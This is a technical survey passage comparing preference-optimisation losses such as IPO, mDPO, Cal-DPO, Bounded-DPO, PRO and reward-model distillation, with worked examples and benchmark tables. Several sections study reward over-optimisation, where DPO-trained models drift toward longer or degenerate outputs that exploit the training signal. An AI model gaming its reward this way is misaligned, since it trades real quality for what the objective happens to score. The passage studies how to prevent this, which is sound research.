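If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first response and the dataset records all their votes, IPO's expected loss is lowest at a margin of $m = p - \tfrac12$. When nine in ten judges prefer the first response, this margin is 0.4, compared with 2.2 for DPO. Even when the vote is unanimous, IPO's margin is finite, at 0.5.

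*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) explains the difference by treating both methods as classifiers that predict which response won. DPO trains on a label of 100% for the chosen response, and IPO in effect trains on a label of $\sigma(1/2)$, about 62%. A developer could therefore keep DPO's logistic loss and soften the label to $1 - \varepsilon$. The best margin would then be $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. For larger margins, the derivative would level off at $\varepsilon$, so the loss would pull them back less strongly than IPO's does.

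IPO gives the two policies in the three-response example the same loss, 2.88, because both have a margin of 2.197. Policies at the target margin also have the same loss as each other. A policy with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for A, B and C has a loss of zero, and so does one with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90.

IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO in the Pythia experiments, but its results elsewhere are mixed. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with both methods and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with those of the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses. The average win rates on TL;DR were 64.3% for IPO and 64.4% for DPO, but on Anthropic's dialogue data they were 59.2% for IPO and 64.3% for DPO. IPO can also be hard to tune. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues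 (2026) used a learning rate ten times lower than for most other methods, a $\beta$ of 0.8 and length normalisation to get good results from it.

### A threshold for the chosen response

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, added a term that depends on the chosen response alone. Their method, mDPO, is for models that answer questions about images. They had found that DPO worked about equally well after they deleted every image from the training pairs, which suggests that the model was learning from the text and ignoring the picture. Their main remedy is a second kind of comparison, in which the response stays the same but one copy comes with the original image and the other with a small crop of it. The anchor is a further term:

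$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = 0 \text{ by default.}$$

The anchor's derivative with respect to the chosen response's implicit reward is $-\sigma(\delta - \hat r_\theta)$. This is −1/2 when the reward equals the threshold $\delta$, and approaches −1 far below it and 0 far above it. The rejected response doesn't appear in the formula, so a large margin doesn't by itself shrink the gradient. Wang and colleagues say the anchor forces the chosen response's reward to be positive, but it only raises the reward gradually, and other terms can outweigh it.

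DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, puts a similar anchor inside the logistic function by subtracting $\lambda \max(0, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ from the margin. This anchor is easier to evade, because lowering the rejected response's probability offsets the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, the drifted policy could cancel the penalty by cutting B's probability from 1% to about 0.0006%, leaving A at 9% and C at 91%.

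In the three-response example, mDPO's anchor term is 0.44 for the steady policy and 1.69 for the drifted one, so it penalises the drift. A policy can still meet the threshold while moving probability to C. For example, keeping A at its original 0.40 and making it nine times as probable as B raises C from 0.20 to 0.56. But the anchor term keeps falling as A's probability rises further, so the full loss is lowest when A has all the probability.

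Wang and colleagues tested the anchor by removing parts of mDPO. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons. GPT-4 scored its answers on MMHal-Bench, a test of whether answers describe things that aren't in the image, and a second benchmark counted responses that mention absent objects:

| Training | Score out of 6 | Hallucination rate | Responses with absent objects |
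|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image comparisons | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The anchor adds only 0.08 points to plain DPO but 0.46 when the image comparisons are present. One possible reason is that the image comparisons lower the chosen response's probability given the cropped image. Through shared parameters, this could also lower its probability given the full image, which the anchor would resist. A second anchor that pushed the rejected response's reward below zero made little difference. The score rose to 2.98, but the share of responses that mentioned absent objects also rose, to 29.3%.

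The table supports using the anchor with image comparisons, but only for one small model. It is weaker evidence about overoptimisation, because each row gives only a single final score. On a third benchmark, the mDPO model mentioned fewer of the objects in the image than the DPO model (67.4% against 74.1%), so some of the fall in hallucination may come from mentioning fewer objects overall.

### Targets for both responses

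Cal-DPO sets a target for each response separately. Xiao and colleagues wanted implicit rewards to match the true rewards in size as well as in order. With $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal}} = -\log \sigma(u_w - u_l) + \left(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The true rewards are unknown, so Xiao and colleagues assume a reward of 1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one. As the gap between $u_w$ and $u_l$ grows, the gradient of the logistic term vanishes and leaves $2(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta})$ and $2(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta})$, which grow in magnitude with the distance from each target. A policy therefore can't make up for a chosen response that is too improbable by making the rejected one even less probable.

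At $\beta = 1$ in the three-response example, the targets imply probabilities of 0.66 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.10 for C. The logistic term pushes A and B somewhat past their targets, so minimising the full loss leaves C with only 0.045. This rules out the drifted policy, but it also cuts C's probability by at least half even though nobody judged C. When A and B are exactly at their targets, C's implicit reward is −0.71, lower than that of B, which lost its only comparison. Nothing in the data supports this ranking. It arises because the probabilities must sum to 1. Raising A by a factor of 1.65 takes 0.26 of the probability, lowering B by the same factor frees only 0.16, and the remaining 0.10 comes from C.

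For their main test, Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback. These are some of the accuracies on two mathematics benchmarks and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions:

| | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| IPO | 27.1% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| SLiC | 33.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9% | 2.4% | 21.7% |

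The implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO, while under DPO they fell below zero. Cal-DPO also raised the average win rate from 64.4% to 67.5% on TL;DR and from 64.3% to 69.1% on the dialogue data. But SLiC, which depends only on the margin, came within about a point of Cal-DPO on GSM8K, so most of the improvement over DPO on that benchmark doesn't require absolute targets. The IFEval result is better evidence for absolute targets, because no other method in the comparison came close to Cal-DPO.

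In this loss, $\beta$ appears only in the targets, so changing it only moves them. Xiao and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$, which makes the targets more distant, usually worked better. A distant target hardly limits the implicit reward and acts more like a steady push, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one.

### Limiting the rejected response's influence

The DPO loss can always fall further as the rejected response becomes less probable. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, remove this shortcut. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference policies, $\lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the two responses' probability ratios, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the loss becomes

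$$-\log \sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta \log z_w - \beta \log\big(\lambda z_l + 1 - \lambda\big).$$

Lowering the probability of the rejected response, even to zero, adds at most $\beta \log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ to $M$, which is about 0.07 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Any further increase in $M$ has to come from the chosen response.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen response's log-probability is $-\beta\,\sigma(-M)$. For the rejected response it is

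$$\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\frac{\lambda z_l}{\lambda z_l + 1 - \lambda}.$$

The fraction is 1 in DPO, but here it shrinks to zero as $z_l$ does, so the downward push on an already improbable response vanishes. The upward push on the chosen response continues, because $M$ can't become large until that response becomes more probable.

A floor under the chosen response's probability follows in two lines. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so $M = 0$. If every step lowers the loss on the pair, $M$ never goes below zero, and therefore

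$$\log z_w \ge \log(\lambda z_l + 1 - \lambda) \ge \log(1-\lambda), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability, so its log-probability falls by at most 0.69. This is far less than the fall Mouiche and Bahi measured for DPO on Pythia. However, the condition is demanding because ordinary training lowers the average loss over many pairs, and the loss on one pair can rise during training. Cho and colleagues prove the lower bound only for a single pair per prompt.

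In the three-response example at $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.69 at the start, 0.29 for the steady policy and 1.19 for the drifted one, so training that always lowers the loss can't arrive at the drifted policy. Still, the lower bound on A's probability is only 0.20, so C's could rise to almost 0.80. A's probability also has no upper bound short of 1, where the loss is lowest.

Cho and colleagues directly tested responses outside the comparisons in a toy problem with four prompts and four responses to each. DPO and DPO-Positive raised the probability of some of these responses, whereas Bounded-DPO did not. With real models, they measured benchmark performance. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.3 on IFEval with DPO, 26.5 with DPO-Positive and 27.2 with Bounded-DPO, and its GSM8K accuracies were 27.5%, 29.0% and 30.0%, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.7 on IFEval with DPO and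 74.3 with Bounded-DPO. They ran each configuration once, and because IFEval has 541 prompts, a score near 70 has a standard error of about two points. The consistent ordering is encouraging, but the individual differences are too small to be strong evidence.

### Fixing the pair's total

Asadi and colleagues describe a loss on the margin as one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of the two responses. They add a constraint that links both probabilities to the reference policy, without choosing a target for either response. One version of their method, C-3DPO, penalises $\lambda(u_w + u_l)^2$, which keeps the two implicit rewards close to equal and opposite. Another penalises changes in the pair's total probability.

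The second version looks much better in the three-response example. If A and B must keep their total probability of 0.80 and A is nine times as probable as B, the only solution is the steady policy. Under the first version, the margin can't exceed $\log 4$, and reaching that limit would give A a probability of 0.80, B 0.20 and C 0.

The order reversed with real text. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare answers to 200 held-out prompts. The equal-and-opposite version did better against DPO. Long responses may explain why. In the pair about South Africa, the rejected answer had a log-probability of −6 and the chosen one −40, so the rejected answer held almost all of the pair's total probability. Holding that total constant would have prevented the rejected answer's probability from falling.

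Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, avoid this problem by using average probabilities per token. For each response they take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $\bar\pi = \pi^{1/|y|}$, and they penalise

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

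Per-token averaging makes long responses comparable, but the averages don't sum to one over all responses. For example, two fluent answers can each have an average of 0.8. So keeping the sum of two responses' averages constant doesn't conserve the probability left for other responses.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method nevertheless raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% under DPO to 25.0%. DPO lowered the model's average on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.3 points, while the new method raised it by 3.0. The method also normalises the main loss by length, but Im and colleagues report that the penalty improved win rates more than length normalisation alone.

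They also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in likelihood. In the DPO-trained Llama model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in a response was typically about 10. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme falls. A chosen response can therefore lose a lot of probability while most of its text stays about as likely, which may be why displacement and better writing often occur together.

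### When the compared responses are a tiny share

The three-response example makes value anchors look stronger than they are, because C is the only uncompared response, so fixing the probabilities of A and B also fixes C's. Suppose instead that C stands for every other response the model might write, and that the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.0004 each and C a total of 0.9992. At $\beta = 1$, Cal-DPO's targets change A to 0.00066, B to 0.00024 and the total for C to 0.9991. The loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides that total, so the policy could give all of it to one terrible response.

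The same holds for any method in this section. Let $p$ be the total probability that the trained policy gives to the compared responses for a prompt, and let $q$ be any distribution over the uncompared ones. If a policy keeps each compared response's probability and spreads the remaining $1 - p$ according to $q$, its loss is the same for every choice of $q$. For responses of a hundred tokens or more, $p$ is usually close to 0, so value anchors place almost no direct limit on what the model writes.

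Any useful effect on uncompared text has to come through shared parameters. The earlier one-number model, in which learning to prefer "No" to "Never" also made "Yes" more probable, shows how this could happen. Minimising each loss over that single number, with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ for Bounded-DPO and no image term for mDPO, gives these probabilities:

| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (uncompared) |
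|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| DPO, stopped at a margin of $\log 9$ | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| IPO | 33.7% | 20.5% | 45.8% |
| DPO with mDPO's anchor | 33.9% | 20.7% | 45.4% |
| Bounded-DPO | 35.6% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Cal-DPO | 36.7% | 25.7% | 37.6% |

DPO's loss has no minimum here, and the probability of "Yes" would approach 100% if training continued. Every other method stops well short of that. The anchors work because "No" also loses probability as the number falls, so limiting the fall in "No" also limits the rise in "Yes". IPO does about as well as mDPO's anchor by stopping at a modest margin. None of the methods reduces "Yes" below its original 20%, because training can separate the compared answers only by moving the number in the wrong direction. With mDPO's anchor, the implicit reward of "No" ends at −0.17, below the threshold of zero.

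In real models, with billions of parameters, some changes will lower the probabilities of the compared responses and others won't. An anchor on the chosen response should resist the shared shift in hidden states that Li and colleagues found, because that shift nearly cancels in the margin but not in the chosen response's own implicit reward. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. But if a change raises the probability of a bad response outside the comparison and leaves the probabilities of both compared responses the same, no anchor term changes.

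Keeping probability on the compared responses is also not always desirable. Asadi and colleagues observed that their best models usually came from raising the probability of some unseen answers. Better answers than the chosen one often exist, and a model can learn to write them only by giving them more probability.

### Where the constants come from

IPO's 1/2 comes from how it codes votes and concerns only a difference in reward. The other constants set an absolute level, which somebody has to choose. A threshold of zero in mDPO means that the chosen response should be at least as probable as it was under the reference policy. Wang and colleagues say that the right value depends on the data and the behaviour developers want, but their ablations vary which responses have an anchor, not the anchor's value. Xiao and colleagues justify rewards of 1/2 and −1/2 by reporting that they work well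 in practice.

Normalisation can make such targets impossible to meet in general. Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair and $\beta = 0.1$, so that Cal-DPO's targets are log ratios of +5 and −5. If the policy met them on all pairs, the average probability ratio would be $(e^5 + e^{-5})/2 \approx 74$, but it has to be 1. If half of the reference policy's output gains probability at the expense of the other half, its probability can at most double on average, a log ratio of only 0.69. A model can still reach +5 on its training responses, because they make up so little of the total probability. But it has to raise them far more than similar responses it hasn't seen, which amounts to memorising them.

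A constant that is the same for every pair also ignores how good the responses are. As Viano and colleagues point out, the two responses to a prompt may both be excellent or both be poor. A model should imitate both in the first case and avoid both in the second, but the preference label is the same either way. An anchor that always favours the chosen response will make a bad response more probable whenever the alternative was worse.

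### Ratings and coarse absolute labels

Many datasets contain more than the winner of each comparison. UltraFeedback, for example, has scores from GPT-4. Viano and colleagues use the difference between the two scores, $\Delta_{\hat r}$, which they call the rating gap. Their first method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the gap from the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\right).$$

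A developer who trusts the ratings sets a small $\beta_1$. With $\beta = \beta_1 = 0.1$ and a gap of two points, the gradient's weight is still one half at a margin of 2, where DPO's weight has fallen to 0.12. RDPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs with a clear difference in quality, but, as with DPO, no finite margin minimises its loss.

Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared term to the DPO loss, $(\Delta_{\hat r} - m)^2/2V$, where $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the ratings. This gives each pair its own target margin. At the value they used, $V = 0.01$, the squared term dominates, and the margin that minimises the loss exceeds the rating gap $m$ by less than 0.005.

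The theoretical benefit is large if the ratings are accurate. The known error bounds for learning from comparisons alone grow exponentially with the range of the true reward, because a judge who almost always picks the better response reveals little about how much better it is. Viano and colleagues' bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially, but it depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model can represent. Adding a chi-squared penalty lets them prove a bound that depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy, but they found that this penalty could make RDPO unstable in practice.

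They compared their methods with six others by training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and testing each on two benchmarks. RDPO was the best method in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the rest. When they swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO's results hardly changed at $\beta_1 = 1/10$ but quickly got worse at $\beta_1 = 1/40$. ML-RDPO can use pairs without ratings, and it still did better than DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

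Both methods act only on the margin, so the steady and drifted policies have equal losses however A and B are rated. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not use the individual ratings, and they call for algorithms that do.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does use absolute labels, though for a separate reward model. For each response, the model predicts an average quality $r$ and a spread $s$ that represents disagreement between people. Comparisons can't determine either on an absolute scale, because adding a constant to every $r$, or multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same number, leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, and so classify it as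 bad, normal or good.

Two thresholds are enough because they supply two equations for two unknowns. If $q_k$ is the probability of exceeding threshold $k$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 90% of the time and the upper one 30% of the time has an average quality of 0.42 and a spread of 1.11. Most datasets lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models or language-model judges. They set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The resulting scale is absolute only relative to the training set, and it inherits any bias in the scorer.

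Even a perfect absolute rating needs adjusting before it can serve as the target for an implicit reward. In DPO's derivation, the true reward equals the implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the correct target is the rating minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. If the reference policy answers a prompt excellently every time, for example, all its answers deserve high ratings, but their implicit rewards can't average more than zero. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is a kind of average rating over every response the reference policy might give, with extra weight on the best ones, so estimating it requires sampling and rating responses beyond the compared pair.

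## Constraining responses that were never compared

A value anchor fixes the probabilities of the compared responses, but the remaining probability can go to any other response without changing the loss. To restrict those other responses, a method needs information about them, even though nobody has judged them. The reference policy can supply this information if training treats every unjudged response as average. Otherwise, a reward model has to predict it or annotators have to label new samples. Importance weighting reduces the influence of old comparisons as the policy moves away from them, but it adds no information about unjudged responses.

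### Two parts of the DPO loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from a term that the DPO loss already contains. Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first of two responses, and let $m$ be its implicit reward minus the other's. Because $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$, the expected loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m) = -\left(p - \tfrac12\right)m + R(m), \qquad R(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

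The first term is called the optimiser and $R$ the regulariser. The optimiser raises the preferred response's implicit reward and lowers the other's at a constant rate. The regulariser has its minimum at $m = 0$ and pulls the two implicit rewards back together. When the judges are unanimous, the optimiser's slope is −1/2 and the regulariser's is $\sigma(m) - \tfrac12$. As the margin grows, the regulariser's slope approaches +1/2 and the two almost cancel, so DPO's gradient fades no matter how improbable the chosen response has become.

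Averaged over all pairs, the loss splits into a separate term for each response, $-\beta\, s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$, where $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn response, minus one half. The same term can therefore use feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or a rating.

The regulariser contains no preference label, so a developer can compute it for any two responses, judged or not. When it is computed over all possible pairs, it reaches its minimum only if every implicit reward is equal. The policy must then equal the reference policy, because probabilities sum to one. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only for the labelled pair, so it restrains only the margin between those two responses. Guo and colleagues prove that when the regulariser covers all pairs, any optimal policy multiplies the probability of every uncompared response by the same constant.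 The factor is larger for responses with a positive score and smaller for those with a negative score.

### One hyper response for everything else

Nobody can enumerate all pairs of responses. Sampling extra ones would help, but Guo and colleagues put the cost of generating text at 10 to 100 times that of training on it, and a finite sample would still leave most responses out. Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), groups all uncompared responses into a single *hyper response* $\mathcal H$. Its probability is whatever the compared responses leave over, so no sampling is necessary:

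$$r_{\mathcal H} = \beta \log \frac{1 - \pi_\theta(y_w) - \pi_\theta(y_l)}{1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + R(r_w - r_{\mathcal H}) + R(r_l - r_{\mathcal H}).$$

This is DPO with two invented comparisons, in which the hyper response ties with both the chosen and the rejected response.

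In the three-response example, C is the hyper response. DPO gives the steady and drifted policies the same loss, but here the steady policy has a loss of 1.83 and the drifted one 4.25. This loss has a single minimum, at probabilities of about 0.69 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.16 for C.

PRO also does well in the one-number model, where learning to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" more probable. Under PRO, the probability of "Yes" rises from 20% to only 26%, while it reaches 38% under Cal-DPO, the best of the value anchors in this model.

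Both examples make PRO look more effective than it is, as they did the value anchors, because each has only one uncompared response. Guo and colleagues' theorem fixes the total probability of the hyper response but not how the policy divides it among the uncompared responses. They consider this a minor loss because the fixed total keeps any one response's probability from growing without limit, and nearly all uncompared responses start out extremely improbable. But when responses are long, the hyper response holds almost all the probability, so the fixed total hardly limits any single response, as with value anchors.

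The experiments make this limitation plainer. For real text the hyper response's probability stays so close to one that its implicit reward is practically zero, so Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero in every run they report. What remains is the DPO loss plus $R(r_w) + R(r_l)$, which pulls each compared response's implicit reward towards zero. For a single pair, the minimum lies at rewards of about +0.76 and −0.76. In practice, then, PRO is a close relative of Cal-DPO, with a pull that levels off at large distances where Cal-DPO's keeps growing. Uncompared responses feel it only through shared parameters. (Making the same substitution in the one-number model, where the hyper response is far from holding all the probability, would let "Yes" rise to 49%.)

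### Length and win rate

Guo and colleagues used response length as a sign of reward hacking. They trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$ and evaluated it at intervals. DeepSeek-V3 judged the model's answers against the dataset's chosen responses.

Two of the baselines, KTO and NCA, don't need pairs. KTO learns from responses labelled desirable or undesirable, which it measures against a reference point, and NCA learns from numerical scores. Neither depends only on a margin, so Guo and colleagues expected both to avoid the problem.

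As DPO training went on, responses grew much longer and the win rate fell substantially. Under PRO, response length and win rate stayed near their values at the first evaluation, whether training used pairs or single labels. KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Guo and colleagues report no such decline for NCA.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the shape of KTO's loss makes it hard to raise a desirable response's reward once training on other examples has pushed it well below the baseline, though they didn't test this separately. The loss applies the sigmoid $\sigma$ directly, without a logarithm, and the sigmoid is flat at both ends, so the gradient for such a response nearly vanishes. At a sigmoid input of −5, the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.007, whereas that of $\log\sigma$ is 0.993. NCA and PRO use $\log\sigma$, so they can still raise the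 response's reward.

The result shows that making the loss depend on more than the margin doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about how much quality was lost, because the judge was asked to pick the more "helpful, harmless and concise" answer, so longer answers would have lost some comparisons even if they were otherwise as good. One shared $\beta$ also doesn't put equal pressure on different methods. When Guo and colleagues tried a range of $\beta$ values for each method, KTO and NCA both clearly beat DPO while keeping length more reasonable, and PRO again did well.

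They also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over the range of $\beta$. ARC is a set of school science questions:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.7% | 51.5% | 2.4% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 61.8% | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 55.4% | 25.7% |
| NCA | 17.2% | 58.6% | 26.4% |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2% | 61.3% | 29.0% |
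| PRO, single labels | 20.5% | 59.8% | 30.1% |

PRO gains most on IFEval, the benchmark on which Cal-DPO also stood out.

PRO can still fail when desirable responses are scarce. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the desirable responses from the dialogue data and trained on the rest. With its usual settings, PRO reached a win rate of only 5.57%, KTO reached 22.56%, and both models produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ tenfold and a hundredfold did not help either model. Multiplying the regulariser's weight by seven fixed PRO, raising its win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it had reached on the full dataset. Their explanation is that $\beta$ changes how quickly the regulariser's pull reaches its maximum, but only the weight can raise that maximum. The hyper response did not prevent the collapse by itself, and developers still have to tune the weight.

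### Distilling an explicit reward model

PRO treats all uncompared responses alike. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate reward model to distinguish between them.

Fisch and colleagues examine which uncompared responses DPO favours, using a bag-of-words policy, which ignores word order and gives each word one adjustable score. If the chosen response is "yes thank you" and the rejected one is "no thank you", training raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no". The policy then comes to favour "yes yes yes" over the chosen response. They prove more generally that, under such a policy, a string repeating the word most over-represented in the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, gains probability relative to the chosen response. The collapse of real models into one repeated token looks similar,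 although the base model often almost never used that token.

Their remedy first fits a reward model $r$ to the comparisons, then trains the policy to match its differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_1, y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

Any reward model with finite outputs gives each pair a finite target margin, so the margin no longer grows to infinity even when the label is unanimous. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response gets one fixed reward and every rejected response gets another. The prompt-dependent term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels here too, so it need not be estimated.

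The pairs in this loss don't need preference labels, so they can include responses that were never compared. Suppose a reward model scores A 2.2 above B and 0.6 above C. On the pair A and B, the steady and drifted policies both have almost no loss. On the pair A and C, the steady policy still has almost none, but the drifted policy has a loss of about 13. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs can include every response, the policy that minimises the loss is exactly the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. However, the policy also learns the reward model's errors. If the reward model wrongly scored C 3.0 above A, the drifted policy would be the one with almost no loss.

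### Hedging against a wrong reward model

To guard against such errors, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a family of them. Training seeks the policy with the best advantage over the reference policy according to whichever member of the family rates that advantage lowest. The solution turns out to be simple. Each member has its own optimal policy, and the method should pick the one closest to the reference policy, as measured by

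$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

In practice, the method adds this divergence to the distillation loss as a penalty and trains the policy to match whichever reward model fits it best on the current batch.

The divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, whereas the one in DPO's derivation averages over the trained policy's. It is 0.41 for the steady policy and 1.77 for the drifted one. It strongly penalises a policy that abandons ordinary text, but it barely increases when a rare response becomes common. In the earlier example, where a response rises from $10^{-20}$ to 10%, the penalty is only 0.11, against 4.3 for the divergence in DPO's derivation.

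For the main test, Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on TL;DR, relabelled the dataset with it, and drew training sets of 30,000 pairs with a deliberate length bias. The longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. The oracle tends to score longer summaries higher, so the most misleading training sets are those in which the shorter summary usually wins. The policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, and the oracle scored the final summaries.

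When longer summaries won at most half of the pairs, every distilled policy beat DPO and IPO, and distilling a family of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won most of the pairs, distilling a single reward model did best. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without distillation gave no advantage over the distilled policies, so finite targets seem to matter more here than the penalty.

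Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem, so they trained the family's five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models that favoured long ones. A developer who doesn't know which trait the training data favour can't deliberately build such a family. A family made from checkpoints of a single reward model brought no gain.

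Without an artificial bias, distillation made little difference. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy distilled from the family of reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the policy distilled from a single reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the family's policy won 49.7% to 46.9%, and the single reward model's policy tied at 48.2% each.

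The distillation pairs in these experiments came from the preference dataset, so the reward model set a target for each compared pair but never scored an uncompared response during policy training. The results support replacing hard labels with finite, smoother targets. They don't test distillation on responses that nobody compared, which would require new samples. A developer would need to generate those samples only once, and scoring them is much faster than generating them.

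### Reweighting old comparisons

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, locate the failure in the same regulariser as Guo and colleagues, but blame the age of the data. When the margin is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The squared term is the regulariser. If the current policy writes both responses, the average gradient of this term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty. To see why, write $a$ for the log ratio of a response and $g$ for the gradient of its log-probability. The squared term contributes a multiple of

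$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_1 - a_2)(g_1 - g_2)\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[a\,g] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[g].$$

A policy's probabilities sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is zero when the average is over the policy's own responses. The remaining term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[a\,g]$, is twice the gradient of the KL divergence.

The argument fails when the responses were sampled earlier from the reference policy, because $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is then no longer zero. The extra term grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and it lowers the probability of the responses in the dataset, shifting probability to other responses. DPO's implicit regularisation is therefore a reasonable substitute for a KL penalty only near the start of training.

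Importance sampling corrects for this by counting each old pair according to how likely the current policy would be to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the pair's update by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the data were sampled from the reference policy, and that policy can produce every response the current policy can, the weighted average equals the average that new samples from the current policy would give.

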